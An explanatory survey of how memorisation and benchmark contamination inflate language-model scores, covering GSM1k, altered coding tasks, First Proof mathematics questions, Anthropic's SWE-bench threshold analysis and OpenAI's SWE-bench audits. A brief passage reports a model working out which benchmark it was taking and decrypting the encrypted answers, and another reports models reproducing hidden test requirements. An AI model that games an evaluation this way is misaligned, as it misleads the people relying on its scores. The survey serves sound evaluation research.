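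A fairer comparison requires new tasks written to match the old ones. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), the data company Scale AI hired people to write GSM1k, a private set of over a thousand school mathematics questions that resembled GSM8K in style and difficulty. Several families of models did worse on the new questions, by up to 8 points, while the strongest models did about equally well on both sets. Models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8K questions also tended to have a larger gap between their two scores, which supports memorisation as part of the explanation. Even so, all the models could solve many questions that they had not been trained on.

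### Changing what a coding task asks for

Altering existing tasks takes less work than writing new ones. Changing only the wording tests whether a model depends on the exact text of the question, but a memorised solution would still be correct. Changing the required logic makes the old solution wrong.

In *Evaluating Harmful Memorization in LLM Code Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) altered the logic of 378 short Python exercises from MBPP+ (MBPP with more thorough tests) and 1,140 harder tasks from BigCodeBench. They had GPT-5 change one element of each reference solution and then adapt the task description to match.

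One of the exercises asks for a number's binary form as a string. The altered version asks for the same digits in reverse order:

```python
# Original task
def decimal_to_binary(n):
    return bin(n).replace("0b", "")

# Altered task
def decimal_to_binary_rev(n):
    return bin(n)[2:][::-1]
```

For the number 8, Python's `bin` function returns `0b1000`. The original solution removes the `0b` and returns `1000`. The altered one removes the prefix with `[2:]`, then reverses the rest with `[::-1]`, which gives `0001`. A model could get this wrong by giving the old answer, or by reversing the digits but dropping the leading zeros, as people do in ordinary numbers.

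| Input | Old solution | Reversed, zeros at the front dropped | Correct answer to the altered task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1000 | 1 | 0001 |
| 6 | 110 | 11 | 011 |
| 9 | 1001 | 1001 | 1001 |

The inputs 8 and 6 catch both mistakes, but 9 catches neither because its binary digits read the same in both directions. Returning `1000` for 8 would suggest that the model had fallen back on the familiar solution, while returning `1` would show that it had understood the change but mishandled a detail. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B solved the original exercise and failed the altered one, but we can't tell from the failure alone which mistake it made.

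As a control, Zhang and colleagues reworded the original tasks without changing their logic. The table shows the share of tasks that two sizes of Qwen2.5 solved on each benchmark.

| Model | Benchmark | Original | Reworded | Altered logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | MBPP+ | 40.2% | 41.8% | 29.4% |
| 32 billion parameters | MBPP+ | 75.1% | 75.9% | 77.2% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | BigCodeBench | 22.8% | 23.6% | 9.6% |
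| 32 billion parameters | BigCodeBench | 44.0% | 40.7% | 27.0% |

The results on MBPP+ are good evidence that the 32-billion-parameter model didn't need memorised solutions to these exercises. The original solutions are widely available online, but the model did just as well when the exercises were changed so that those solutions were wrong. The smallest model, however, depended on something that the changes disrupted.

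On BigCodeBench, every model large enough for a meaningful comparison did much worse on the altered tasks. The rewording control shows that unfamiliar wording explains little of this drop. Four programmers who compared the two versions of each task rated 79% as equally difficult, 11% as harder and 10% as easier, so the altered tasks were not harder overall. However, the researchers had to write new tests for the altered BigCodeBench tasks, while the reworded tasks kept the original tests. If some of the new tests check things that the task description doesn't mention, they would lower scores on the altered tasks without affecting the control. On MBPP+, the researchers reused the official test inputs and only recalculated the expected outputs, which leaves less room for such errors.

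To find out whether models fell back on the old solutions, Zhang and colleagues combined the drop in accuracy with a measure of similarity:

index = similarity to the original solution × (1 − accuracy on altered tasks ÷ accuracy on original tasks)

The second factor is zero if accuracy rises. Similarity runs from 0 to 1 and averages a comparison of program structure with a comparison of text. For the largest Qwen2.5 model on BigCodeBench, the second factor is 0.39 and the index is 0.114, so the average similarity must have been about 0.30. That is low if the model was mostly repeating the old solutions. Similarity is also hard to interpret because a correct answer to an altered task shares most of its code with the original solution. Running each failed answer on the original task's tests would be more informative, because an answer that passes them solves the old task instead of the new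 one.

Zhang and colleagues say the index doesn't show whether a task was in the training data, and one of their experiments demonstrates this. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on reference solutions to four-fifths of the tasks in BigCodeBench and tested it on the remaining fifth, where the index rose from 0.07 to 0.18. The model had become more likely to apply a familiar pattern where it didn't fit, which is a weakness but not memorisation of those tasks.

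### Measuring a memorisation advantage

Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, made changes that should leave the correct answer unaffected. They define the *memorisation advantage* of a model M on an input x with the correct output y as

ma(M, x, y) = |p(y | x) − p(y | x′)|

Here x comes from the training data, x′ is a similar input that the model has not seen, and p is the probability that the model produces y. Applying this definition directly requires knowing the training data, so the researchers instead measured how suddenly a model's performance falls as the input changes.

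For tasks described in words, they produced five paraphrases, each further from the original than the last. For tasks that start from code, they replaced more and more variable names with random ones. At each level they averaged the scores of three answers, and then calculated

sensitivity = largest drop in the average score from one level to the next

Suppose a model's scores on one task are 0.90, 0.88, 0.85, 0.35, 0.33 and 0.30, starting with the unchanged input. The sensitivity is 0.50, because the score falls from 0.85 to 0.35 in one step. If the scores instead fall evenly from 0.90 to 0.30 in five steps, the sensitivity is 0.12, although the total loss is the same. The theory is that memory of a specific text fails suddenly when the text no longer matches, while general skill declines gradually.

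Djiré and colleagues tested eight open code models on 19 benchmarks. Most had a sensitivity below 0.4 on tasks that ask for code from a description, but StarCoder had about 0.8 on APPS, a large set of programming problems. This fits with StarCoder's training data, which is known to have included APPS. According to the paper, that data also included CodeContest, another of the benchmarks, but StarCoder's sensitivity there was not unusually high. Either StarCoder memorised APPS and not CodeContest, or the method failed to detect that it had memorised CodeContest.

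The researchers found surprisingly low sensitivity on two benchmarks that many people suspect of contamination. On Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs from 2014, sensitivity was 0.2 to 0.4, compared with 0.5 to 0.8 on the other program-repair benchmarks. On CVEFixes, which contains repairs of known security flaws, it was below 0.1. They suggest that the models had learned general patterns instead of memorising individual bugs.

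That conclusion is too strong. Djiré and colleagues acknowledge that a model may recognise a bug even with new variable names if it has seen many slightly different copies, and old, popular bugs are the most likely to have many copies. Low sensitivity can also result from poor performance. A model that calls every piece of code vulnerable has a sensitivity of zero, since renaming variables doesn't change its answer. High sensitivity is ambiguous too, because a model with weak general knowledge may fail when the wording is unusual. ConDefects had the highest sensitivity of the repair benchmarks, at about 0.7 for most models, although its makers designed it to avoid data leakage.

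### Open problems that someone had already solved

A model can't recall a solution that doesn't exist, so unsolved problems should provide the clearest test. Much of the evidence comes from mathematics, where people can often check a solution step by step. But checking that a proof is correct is easier than checking that nobody had found it before.

Thomas Bloom runs an online database of the hundreds of problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, announced in a post that GPT-5 had solved ten of the unsolved ones. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). GPT-5 had found the solutions in papers that Bloom hadn't known about, which is look-up rather than memorisation. Weil deleted the post. The case also showed that "open" in the database means only that Bloom doesn't know of a solution.

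*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng and colleagues, 2026) checked for this more carefully. The researchers ran Google's Gemini on 700 problems that the database listed as open. An automatic checker removed most of the unpromising answers, and human experts then judged whether the rest were correct and new. Of the 13 problems the project settled, eight already had a solution in the literature, and the solutions to the other five appeared to be new.

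Feng and colleagues warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces an argument from its training data without citing it. The experts' search reduces this risk but can't remove it, because a solution may be in an obscure paper, use different terminology or follow from a more general theorem. An earlier solution is more likely to have gone unnoticed when a problem has received little attention.

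Computer-checked proofs don't solve this problem. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) notes that such a proof establishes a formal result, but that its novelty needs separate evidence. In August 2026 OpenAI presented ten further results, from its model Astra, with formal proofs. SiliconANGLE reports that Bloom called them "big news". His opinion is useful evidence because he had rejected the earlier claim.

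### Questions with unpublished answers

First Proof uses questions that mathematicians have solved but whose solutions they have not published. For the first batch, in February 2026, Abouzaid and colleagues chose ten questions from their own research, each with a proof of roughly five pages or less. They published the questions with encrypted answers and released the answers about a week later. Howlett (2026) reports in *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet* that, in the group's own tests, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think produced correct proofs for only two of the ten.

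Even for these questions, related material was already public. Martin Hairer, who wrote the first question, had a sketch of a proof on his website. GPT-5.2 Pro cited the sketch as if it were a full proof and failed to fill in the details, so the public material did not help it succeed. Howlett writes that a nearly identical proof already existed for the ninth question, which the models answered correctly. Joe Kileel, who wrote that question, describes a looser connection to a 2024 paper he co-wrote, which proved a simpler version of the result. The model's best answer used the same equations as his own answer but proved by a different argument that they worked.

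The model's solution to the tenth question was better than the one Tamara Kolda, who wrote the question, had prepared. She then searched for the main idea and found it in an older paper. The model may have recalled the idea from that paper or elsewhere, but it still had to match the idea to her problem.

These cases show the difference between recalling a solution and recalling a technique. A model that has memorised a proof of the exact statement it is given only has to write it down, whereas one that has memorised a related proof has to find the connection, change the parts that don't carry over and check that the result still holds. Mathematicians routinely adapt known proofs in this way, so counting every remembered technique as memorisation would mean that their work wasn't independent either.

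*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter test than the first batch. The organisers first tried the candidate questions on several models through a service that retained no data, and dropped two because the literature nearly answered them. They then ran four AI systems themselves, and at least two experts graded each answer. At least one system solved seven of the final ten questions, allowing for minor corrections.

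Nature reported that the problems had not appeared in training data, but some of the arguments needed to solve them had. Three systems solved Problem 2, in discrete geometry, by adapting Richard Schwartz's published proof of a similar result. Two of them even reused his diagram labels, B, T, D and H, without citing his paper. The reused labels are good evidence that these systems had used the paper. They could have recalled it from training, or they could have looked it up, since they could download papers during the test.

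At the other end of the range, one system solved Problem 5, on randomly evolving equations, with an approach that differed from the human solution and impressed the referees. On Problem 4, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a theorem from an earlier paper by the question's author. The theorem would have settled the problem immediately, but it does not appear in that paper. An auditor who trusted the citation would have recorded the answer as recall or look-up.

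The selection of questions affects the scores. The organisers' preliminary models failed on all ten questions of the second batch, so the set is probably harder than research questions of this length usually are. Human help can raise the scores. OpenAI published its own attempts at the first batch, and its *First Proof submissions* acknowledges that people chose the best of several attempts for some problems. The company's chief scientist thought six of the ten answers were probably correct, but this number isn't comparable with results from systems that worked alone.

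A third batch of ten problems followed in October 2026. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved seven and ProofCouncil, which had also taken part in the second batch, solved nine. Both systems could search the web for related results, but they should not have been able to find the solutions, which the organisers released only after the evaluation.

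### The refutation of the 3SUM hypothesis

The answers to First Proof's questions already existed, but in October 2026 an AI model settled a computer science question that nobody had answered. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether a list of n numbers contains three that add up to zero. A well-known method takes about n² steps, and according to the 3SUM hypothesis, no method could reduce the exponent below 2. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refutes the hypothesis with a method whose exponent is 1.9992. The paper also lowers the exponent from 3 to 2.9995 for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and the two researchers simplified and strengthened it.

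An overlooked earlier solution is much less plausible here than for an obscure Erdős problem. Computer scientists had used the 3SUM hypothesis for decades to argue that many other problems have no fast solution. A published refutation would have undermined all those arguments, so specialists would have noticed it. The training data probably contained many papers that assumed the hypothesis was true, so recalling them would have led the model away from the answer.

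The model must have relied on techniques from those papers and others, as the human experts did. But premise 4 of the original argument is about the solution, and there was none to memorise. Someone who explains this proof by "memory" has to mean memory of methods, which we normally call knowledge of a subject.

A single success of this kind doesn't show how often models can solve new problems, because companies announce their successes and seldom report how many problems they tried. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) tests models on a random sample of published conjectures, which gives a success rate. Researchers still have to search for earlier proofs whenever a model appears to succeed.

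The 3SUM proof makes it harder to argue that a model could not have worked out a difficult answer, so we should expect a higher success rate without recall. But it doesn't show how a model solved a particular public task. A model that can prove new theorems may still recall a well-known bug fix, especially if that takes less work than deriving it.

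## What suspected memorisation does to a benchmark score

A benchmark score is an average over many tasks, so a model can recall some solutions and still have a score that is nearly right. The size of the error depends on how many tasks the model was exposed to and how much the exposure helped. Let e be the exposed share of the tasks, a₁ the model's success rate on those tasks, and a₀ the rate it would have had on the same tasks without exposure. Then

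inflation = e × (a₁ − a₀)

Suppose a model was exposed to 20% of the tasks in a benchmark and solves 95% of those, but would have solved only 75% of them without exposure. If it also solves 75% of the other tasks, its score is 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 75% = 79%, which is 4 points higher than the 75% it would have scored without exposure. Counting every exposed task as a failure would give 60%, which is 15 points too low.

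Many of a benchmark's questions can overlap with a model's training data while barely inflating its score. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta estimated that 52% of Natural Questions, a set of general-knowledge questions, overlapped with the training data, but that this had virtually no effect on the score.

### Why a₀ is hard to find

Nobody can observe a₀, because the model never attempts the exposed tasks without exposure. The obvious substitute is its success rate on the unexposed tasks. OpenAI rescored GPT-3 this way in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), using only the questions that its overlap search had not flagged. On PIQA, a test of common sense about physical objects, the search flagged 29% of the questions, and the score without them was 3 points lower. GPT-3 must have scored about 10 points higher on the flagged questions than on the rest, either because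 it remembered them or because they were easier.

The example with the score of 79% shows how much this matters. In the table, only a₀ changes, and everything an outsider could observe stays the same.

| Exposed tasks compared with the others | a₀ | True inflation | Estimate from the unexposed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 90% | 1 point | 4 points |
| Equally hard | 75% | 4 points | 4 points |
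| Harder | 50% | 9 points | 4 points |

*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that easy items are more likely to appear word for word in training data, because specialists write the hard items and fewer copies of those circulate. If so, the comparison usually overstates how much memorisation inflates the score.

The carry-over to unseen items that Spiesberger and colleagues found on MBPP has the opposite effect. It was even larger on MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, where training on reworded equivalents of half the questions raised accuracy by 16.9 points on that half and 11.4 points on the other half. Someone who estimated a₀ from the other half would miss most of the gain.

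### When inflation changes a ranking

People mostly use scores to compare models, and equal inflation doesn't affect a comparison. If two models would score 70% and 72% without exposure to the solutions and both gain 4 points, the second still leads. If the first gains 4 points and the second gains 1, the first leads 74% to 73%.

Xiao and Cheng looked for such reversals in the rankings of 47 public models on four older benchmarks. They ranked the models on the original questions and again on paraphrases, and the two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.997. No model moved more than three places. In a simulation, they gave half of the models an advantage on half of the questions. The ranking did not change noticeably until the advantage reached about 16 points. In 95% of the real cases, the measured advantage was 3.5 points or less.

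However, paraphrases are a weak control. In the leak experiment by Opoku and Banahene, most of the 25-point gain carried over to paraphrases, so comparing the two wordings would have revealed only 6 points of it. Xiao and Cheng also used newly written questions, which avoid this problem, and the correlation was still 0.972. Their conclusion seems sound for these models, which ranged from weak to strong. It is less reassuring for the top of a leaderboard, where a few points may separate the leading models.

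*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports tests of four open base models, which have not yet had the training that turns them into assistants. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and a question, and let it keep writing after its answer. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test, with the correct answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base did this with 96% of the HumanEval exercises and 80% of the GSM8K questions. When the researchers recalculated the scores with every leaked item marked wrong, ERNIE fell from first place to last.

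Marking these items wrong assumes that a₀ is zero, meaning that the model would have solved none of them without exposure. The table also shows the results if each model would have solved half or 70% of the leaked items it got right.

| Model | Reported average | None solved without exposure | Half solved | 70% solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 85.2 | 68.6 | 76.9 | 80.2 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 80.0 | 75.0 | 77.5 | 78.5 |
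| Hy3-preview-Base | 79.9 | 78.6 | 79.2 | 79.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 78.0 | 76.5 | 77.2 | 77.5 |

ERNIE stays first if the share is above about 65% and comes last if it is below about 52%. A high share is plausible on HumanEval and GSM8K because both are easy by current standards. But the method finds only items that a model recites in full, so it may miss others. The leak is beyond reasonable doubt, but whether the ranking reverses depends on the share, which nobody has measured.

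### Anthropic's threshold analysis

In April 2026 Anthropic published a system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, for Claude Mythos Preview. The model scored 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 77.8% on SWE-bench Pro, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8% and 53.4%. Anthropic checked whether memorisation could explain these gains.

A Claude model compared every patch with the gold patch and estimated the probability that the patch was memorised. It looked for signs such as identical code where other solutions were possible, and was instructed to ignore similarities that any competent programmer would produce. A simpler check searched for copied comments. If either check flagged any model's attempt at a task, Anthropic removed that task for all the models and recalculated their scores. It repeated this for every probability threshold instead of choosing one.

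Mythos Preview kept a substantial lead throughout. At a threshold of 0.7, which removed 8% to 15% of each benchmark, its lead over Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points. Anthropic concluded that memorisation "does not explain" the improvement, but acknowledged that Mythos Preview had probably memorised some solutions. As the filter became looser and flagged tasks returned, the older models' success rates fell while Mythos Preview's stayed about the same, which would make sense if it had memorised solutions to some of the harder tasks.

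Removing tasks for all the models makes the comparison fair, and trying every threshold avoids choosing one that suits a particular result. But neither step shows whether the detector can distinguish memorised patches from original ones. If it gave both kinds the same distribution of probabilities, stricter thresholds would remove them at the same rate, and the lead would hardly change even if it came entirely from memorisation.

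### A critic's simulation

kmdupr33, in *anthropic-error*, a short program posted on GitHub, tried to show this with invented data. The simulated Opus solves 80% of 500 tasks. The simulated Mythos gets the same results, except that it also solves about half of the tasks Opus failed, and every one of these extra successes comes from memory. The detector is imperfect. It gives all patches random probabilities between 0.05 and 0.9, then raises those of the memorised ones by 0.1 to 0.65, up to a maximum of 0.9. The resulting curve resembles Anthropic's, with Mythos far ahead at every threshold.

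However, the program is flawed because it filters each model by that model's own probabilities, whereas Anthropic removed a flagged task for every model. Suppose Opus solves 80 of 100 tasks, and Mythos solves the same 80 plus 10 more from memory. A perfect detector would remove those 10 tasks for Mythos, which would then score 80 out of 90, or 89%. Opus would still be scored on all 100 tasks and get 80%, so Mythos would keep a 9-point lead. If the tasks were removed for both models, both would score 89%.

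The next table gives the average results that the program's probabilities imply under each kind of filter.

| Threshold | Mythos's lead, separate filters | Mythos's lead, shared filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10.0 points | 10.0 points |
| 0.7 | 9.4 points | 4.5 points |
| 0.5 | 9.2 points | 2.7 points |
| 0.3 | 9.0 points | 0.9 points |

With Anthropic's shared filter, most of the simulated lead disappears as the threshold falls, so the simulation doesn't reproduce Anthropic's result. But kmdupr33 is right that a simulation with a worse detector could.

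Anthropic's figures show how many memorised solutions the detector would have to miss for memorisation to explain Mythos Preview's whole lead over Opus 4.6. Suppose Mythos Preview solved every task that Opus 4.6 solved, and all its extra successes came from memory. On Verified, those extra successes were 13.1% of the tasks. If the filter removed 10% of the tasks and the lead was still at least 9.6 points, the detector must have missed about two-thirds of the memorised solutions. On Pro, where the lead was larger, it must have missed about three-quarters.

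Such a high miss rate is possible. The detector compares patches with the gold patch, so it may miss a remembered idea written as different code, and its instructions exclude short, obvious fixes even if the model memorised them. Measuring the miss rate would resolve much of the dispute. If the detector missed only 20% of memorised solutions, a lead that came entirely from memory would have shrunk to about 3 points on Verified, so Anthropic's result would rule out memory as the whole explanation.

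To measure the detector's accuracy, Anthropic could train a model on some known fixes and count how many of the resulting patches the detector flagged. Running the detector on tasks newer than the model's training cut-off would show how often it raises false alarms. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a related check, in which Nvidia tested its training-data filter on artificial cases of contamination. Anthropic would have to plant the fixes in a way that resembles real exposure. *Excess Separability* (2026) warns that detectors calibrated only on items inserted in the first stage of training will underestimate contamination from later stages.

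Anthropic also points to similar gains on internal benchmarks that were in no training data. This is the right kind of evidence, but the section on contamination gives no scores for them, and outsiders can't check them. The system card contains better evidence elsewhere. Mythos Preview scored 97.6% on the March 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, whose problems were newer than its training data, while Opus 4.6 scored 42.3%. A model that improved so much on new mathematics problems probably also improved at programming. *How good is Mythos?*, an outside comparison, found the model about three months ahead of the general trend on SWE-bench Pro and a month or two ahead on many other benchmarks. Memorisation might explain the larger lead on SWE-bench Pro, but it is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

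The evidence supports the same system card's more cautious statement that memorisation is "not a primary explanation". The number of points memorisation added is unknown.

For CharXiv, a test of reading charts, Anthropic estimated a₀ more directly. Most of the questions and answers were in its training data, so it altered 100 items to change their correct answers. Mythos Preview and two competing models all did better on the altered items than on the originals. With so few items, a benefit of a few points from memorisation could go unnoticed, but this method doesn't depend on recognising memorised answers. For MMMU-Pro, another benchmark with images, Anthropic could not write enough comparable variants, so it left out the score.

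### Correcting a score with inserted items

A developer can also prepare for the problem before training. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, propose inserting some randomly chosen test items into the training data and recording the number of copies of each. After training, the developer knows which of these items the model saw, and can use them to convert a membership-inference score, such as Min-K%, into the probability that the model saw any other item.

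The simplest correction gives less weight to items that the model probably saw. A second method also estimates whether the model would have solved each item anyway, using another model's confidence in the correct answer as a guide to difficulty:

corrected score = average of [cᵢ × kᵢ + (1 − cᵢ) × yᵢ]

Here cᵢ is the probability of exposure to item i, kᵢ is the probability that the model would have solved it without exposure, and yᵢ is 1 if the model solved it and 0 if not. If a model solves an item with c = 0.9 and k = 0.5, the item counts as 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55 of a success.

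Wei and colleagues tested this with a pair of Hubble models, using the standard model's results as the true score. They simulated tests of 500 MMLU questions, with 30% of them exposed. The table gives the typical error in percentage points. In the last two rows, the model had seen each exposed question at least 64 times.

| Exposed questions | No correction | Less weight on exposed items | Combined formula |
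|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 1 copy | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Random, 16 copies | 6.4 | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| Random, 64 or 256 copies | 13.1 | 6.4 | 1.8 |
| Easy questions | 0.5 | 7.5 | 11.2 |
| Hard questions | 29.2 | 22.3 | 15.4 |

The exposed share is the same in every row, but the error without correction ranges from 0.5 to 29.2 points. The model would have solved the easy questions anyway, so exposure to them hardly mattered, and correcting for it made the score less accurate. Nearly every exposed hard question went from a failure to a success. Giving the exposed questions less weight didn't help much because it left a test of mostly easier questions. Anthropic's filter has the same weakness when used to estimate a single model's true score, though the weakness is less serious when comparing models on the same remaining tasks.

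Ten inserted items were enough to calibrate the exposure estimates, and passages from Wikipedia often worked as well as benchmark questions. Estimating difficulty took several hundred items. The method therefore takes a developer little effort, but the developer has to plan ahead, and nobody else can use it. Wei and colleagues tested it only with exact copies of short questions. A bug fix that reaches a model through forks, later versions and forum posts would be harder to detect, and nobody has tried the method on such tasks. Wei and colleagues also treat any improvement on unexposed items as real learning, so the method would not correct for the kind of gain that Spiesberger and colleagues found.

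### OpenAI's decisions on SWE-bench

On 23 February 2026, OpenAI said it would no longer report scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to stop too. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months. OpenAI cited the benchmark's faulty tests and the results of its own recall probes, and wrote that gains on Verified increasingly reflected models' exposure to the benchmark in training.

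The audit doesn't establish that last claim, because OpenAI didn't estimate what share of the tasks was exposed or how the models would have done without exposure. If GPT-5.2 relied on memory for all 31 near-impossible tasks that it solved, recall on those tasks added 6.2 points to its score, and recall on ordinary tasks could have added more.

OpenAI recommended the public tasks of SWE-bench Pro instead. The next day, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks. The most common fault was tests that barely checked the requested feature. In one task, users were supposed to be able to register without an email address, but both tests supplied one. In another, the original project had a bug that made "is not one of" behave like "is one of", and the tests required solutions to reproduce it.

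In July 2026 OpenAI published its own audit of Pro. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Investigating agents, supervised by a researcher, judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. The reviewers saw only the flagged tasks, so they would have missed any broken tasks that the filter didn't flag. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro because some models copied fixes from the projects' histories.

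### How faulty tests reward memory

OpenAI gave contamination and faulty tests as separate reasons for dropping Verified, but faulty tests can increase the inflation that contamination causes. In pylint-4551, for example, the hidden tests require a function name that isn't in the task description, but a model that has memorised the gold patch can reproduce it. On such tasks a₀ is close to zero and a₁ may be close to one, so each exposed task can inflate the score by almost one full task. Exposure adds almost nothing on a fair task that the model could solve anyway.

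Two models might each be able to fix 80% of the bugs in a benchmark where 15% of the tasks have tests of this kind. The first has never seen the fixes and fails all of those tasks, so it scores 68%. The second remembers the required names for half of them and fixes 80% of the bugs in that half, so it scores 74%. Memory raised the second model's score by 6 points, but also brought it closer to the 80% of bugs the model can fix. Both scores understate the models' ability, and the gap between them suggests a difference in ability that doesn't exist.

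The results on SWE-bench Pro suggest that models pass many faulty tasks. The best score at the time of OpenAI's audit was 80.3%, or 587 tasks. If 249 tasks were broken, only 482 were sound, so the best model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Weak tests explain some of these passes, since the reviewers named low coverage as the main fault in about 69 tasks. Even if the model passed all of those, it also passed at least 36 broken tasks with a different main fault, or at least 26 using the agents' lower counts. The model may have recalled the missing details, looked them up or guessed them.

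*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* provides more direct evidence from Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests agents on command-line tasks. One task asks for a four-part harmonisation in the style of a Bach chorale. When Kimi K3.1 Pro was asked to list the task's instructions, it included the exact vocal ranges that the hidden tests check, although the instructions give no ranges. Harmony textbooks contain such ranges, so this example alone isn't conclusive. But Kimi K3.1 Pro listed apparent hidden requirements on 34 of 66 tasks, compared with 6 for its predecessor. The paper also cites an earlier study in which the newer model kept following a hidden rule after the researchers changed the task to contradict it. A model that had only guessed a sensible convention should have followed the new instruction.

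Better tests would therefore make memorising a solution less useful, as well as reducing the number of unfair failures. In Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* (2026), an agent writes behavioural tests adapted to each submitted solution, so a model doesn't need to know what the original programmer called a function. But the tests then differ between solutions, and the agent can make mistakes when writing them.

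Weak tests can also raise a score, even if the model has memorised nothing. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests on SWE-bench Verified. Unlike human programmers, the agents had no chance to respond to the maintainers' comments, so this doesn't show that they couldn't write acceptable patches.

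### What the remedies can and cannot do

Private tasks prevent exposure as long as they stay private, but they make a score harder to check. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, gives the example of OpenAI's internal benchmark Expert-SWE. OpenAI reported 73.1% for GPT-5.5 and 68.5% for GPT-5.4, but gave no results for other companies' models and did not describe how it had chosen or checked the tasks. An outside organisation that kept the tasks secret but published its procedure would avoid most of this problem. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) notes that a private test set still prevents only one cause of an inflated score.

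Renewing a benchmark with tasks newer than the models' training cut-offs lets everyone inspect the old tasks. But each new set may be easier or harder than the last, and its makers have to check it just as carefully. Collecting tasks from repositories automatically can introduce faults, as it did in Pro. New tasks also don't stay new for long, since the next generation of models may train on them.

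Canary strings are easy to add to a benchmark's files, but they work only if developers filter for them. They also don't mark the repositories the tasks came from, so a developer could remove every file with the SWE-bench canary and still train on every fix in Django. Encrypting the answers can also fail. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers.

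On some benchmarks, looking up solutions may inflate scores more than memorisation does. Restricting network access and deleting later repository history prevents look-up, but doesn't stop a model from using solutions it has memorised. In Cursor's test on SWE-bench Pro, these restrictions lowered Claude Opus 4.8's score by 14 points.

Many developers now report how much their training data overlaps with benchmarks, but often in a form that is little help in judging the scores. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a search for items from 208 benchmarks and, like *FLUX*, reports the overlap as a share of the training data. The highest rate in any part of the data was 0.026% of documents, but in a collection of a billion documents that would be 260,000, more than enough to contain several entire benchmarks. Readers need to know what share of each benchmark was in the data and how the score changes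 without those items. Meta reported both figures for Llama 3.

Even a score that doesn't change when the exposed items are removed is only limited evidence that the benchmark is sound. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026), a study of brain scans, warns that researchers often misread such a result as proof, so it also tests the models on scans from a separate collection.

JetBrains Research's *The Benchmark Meaning Gap* applies a similar idea to code. The team tested models that other groups had trained for SWE-bench-style tasks on different tasks from Django, the project behind almost half of SWE-bench Verified. The models had improved greatly on SWE-bench, but on the other tasks they got worse more often than better. Part of the reason may be that they had learned to work as agents over many steps, whereas the new tasks asked for a single answer. Still, a gain on SWE-bench can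 come from practice at one kind of task, without the model memorising solutions or getting better at programming in general.

Ganhotra proposes that no one should publish a leaderboard without an audit trail. This would include the results of manual reviews, any requirements that the tests assume but the tasks don't state, the checks for leaks, and a second score on the cleaner tasks. Companies have begun to mention the problem in footnotes. OpenAI added a note about evidence of memorisation to the SWE-bench Pro score in its GPT-5.5 announcement, and Anthropic wrote in its Claude Opus 4.7 announcement that its checks flagged some tasks. To recalculate a score, readers would need a list of the flagged tasks with each model's results. OpenAI published its conclusions about Verified and Pro without the labels for individual tasks, so other researchers can't remove the tasks it found to be broken.
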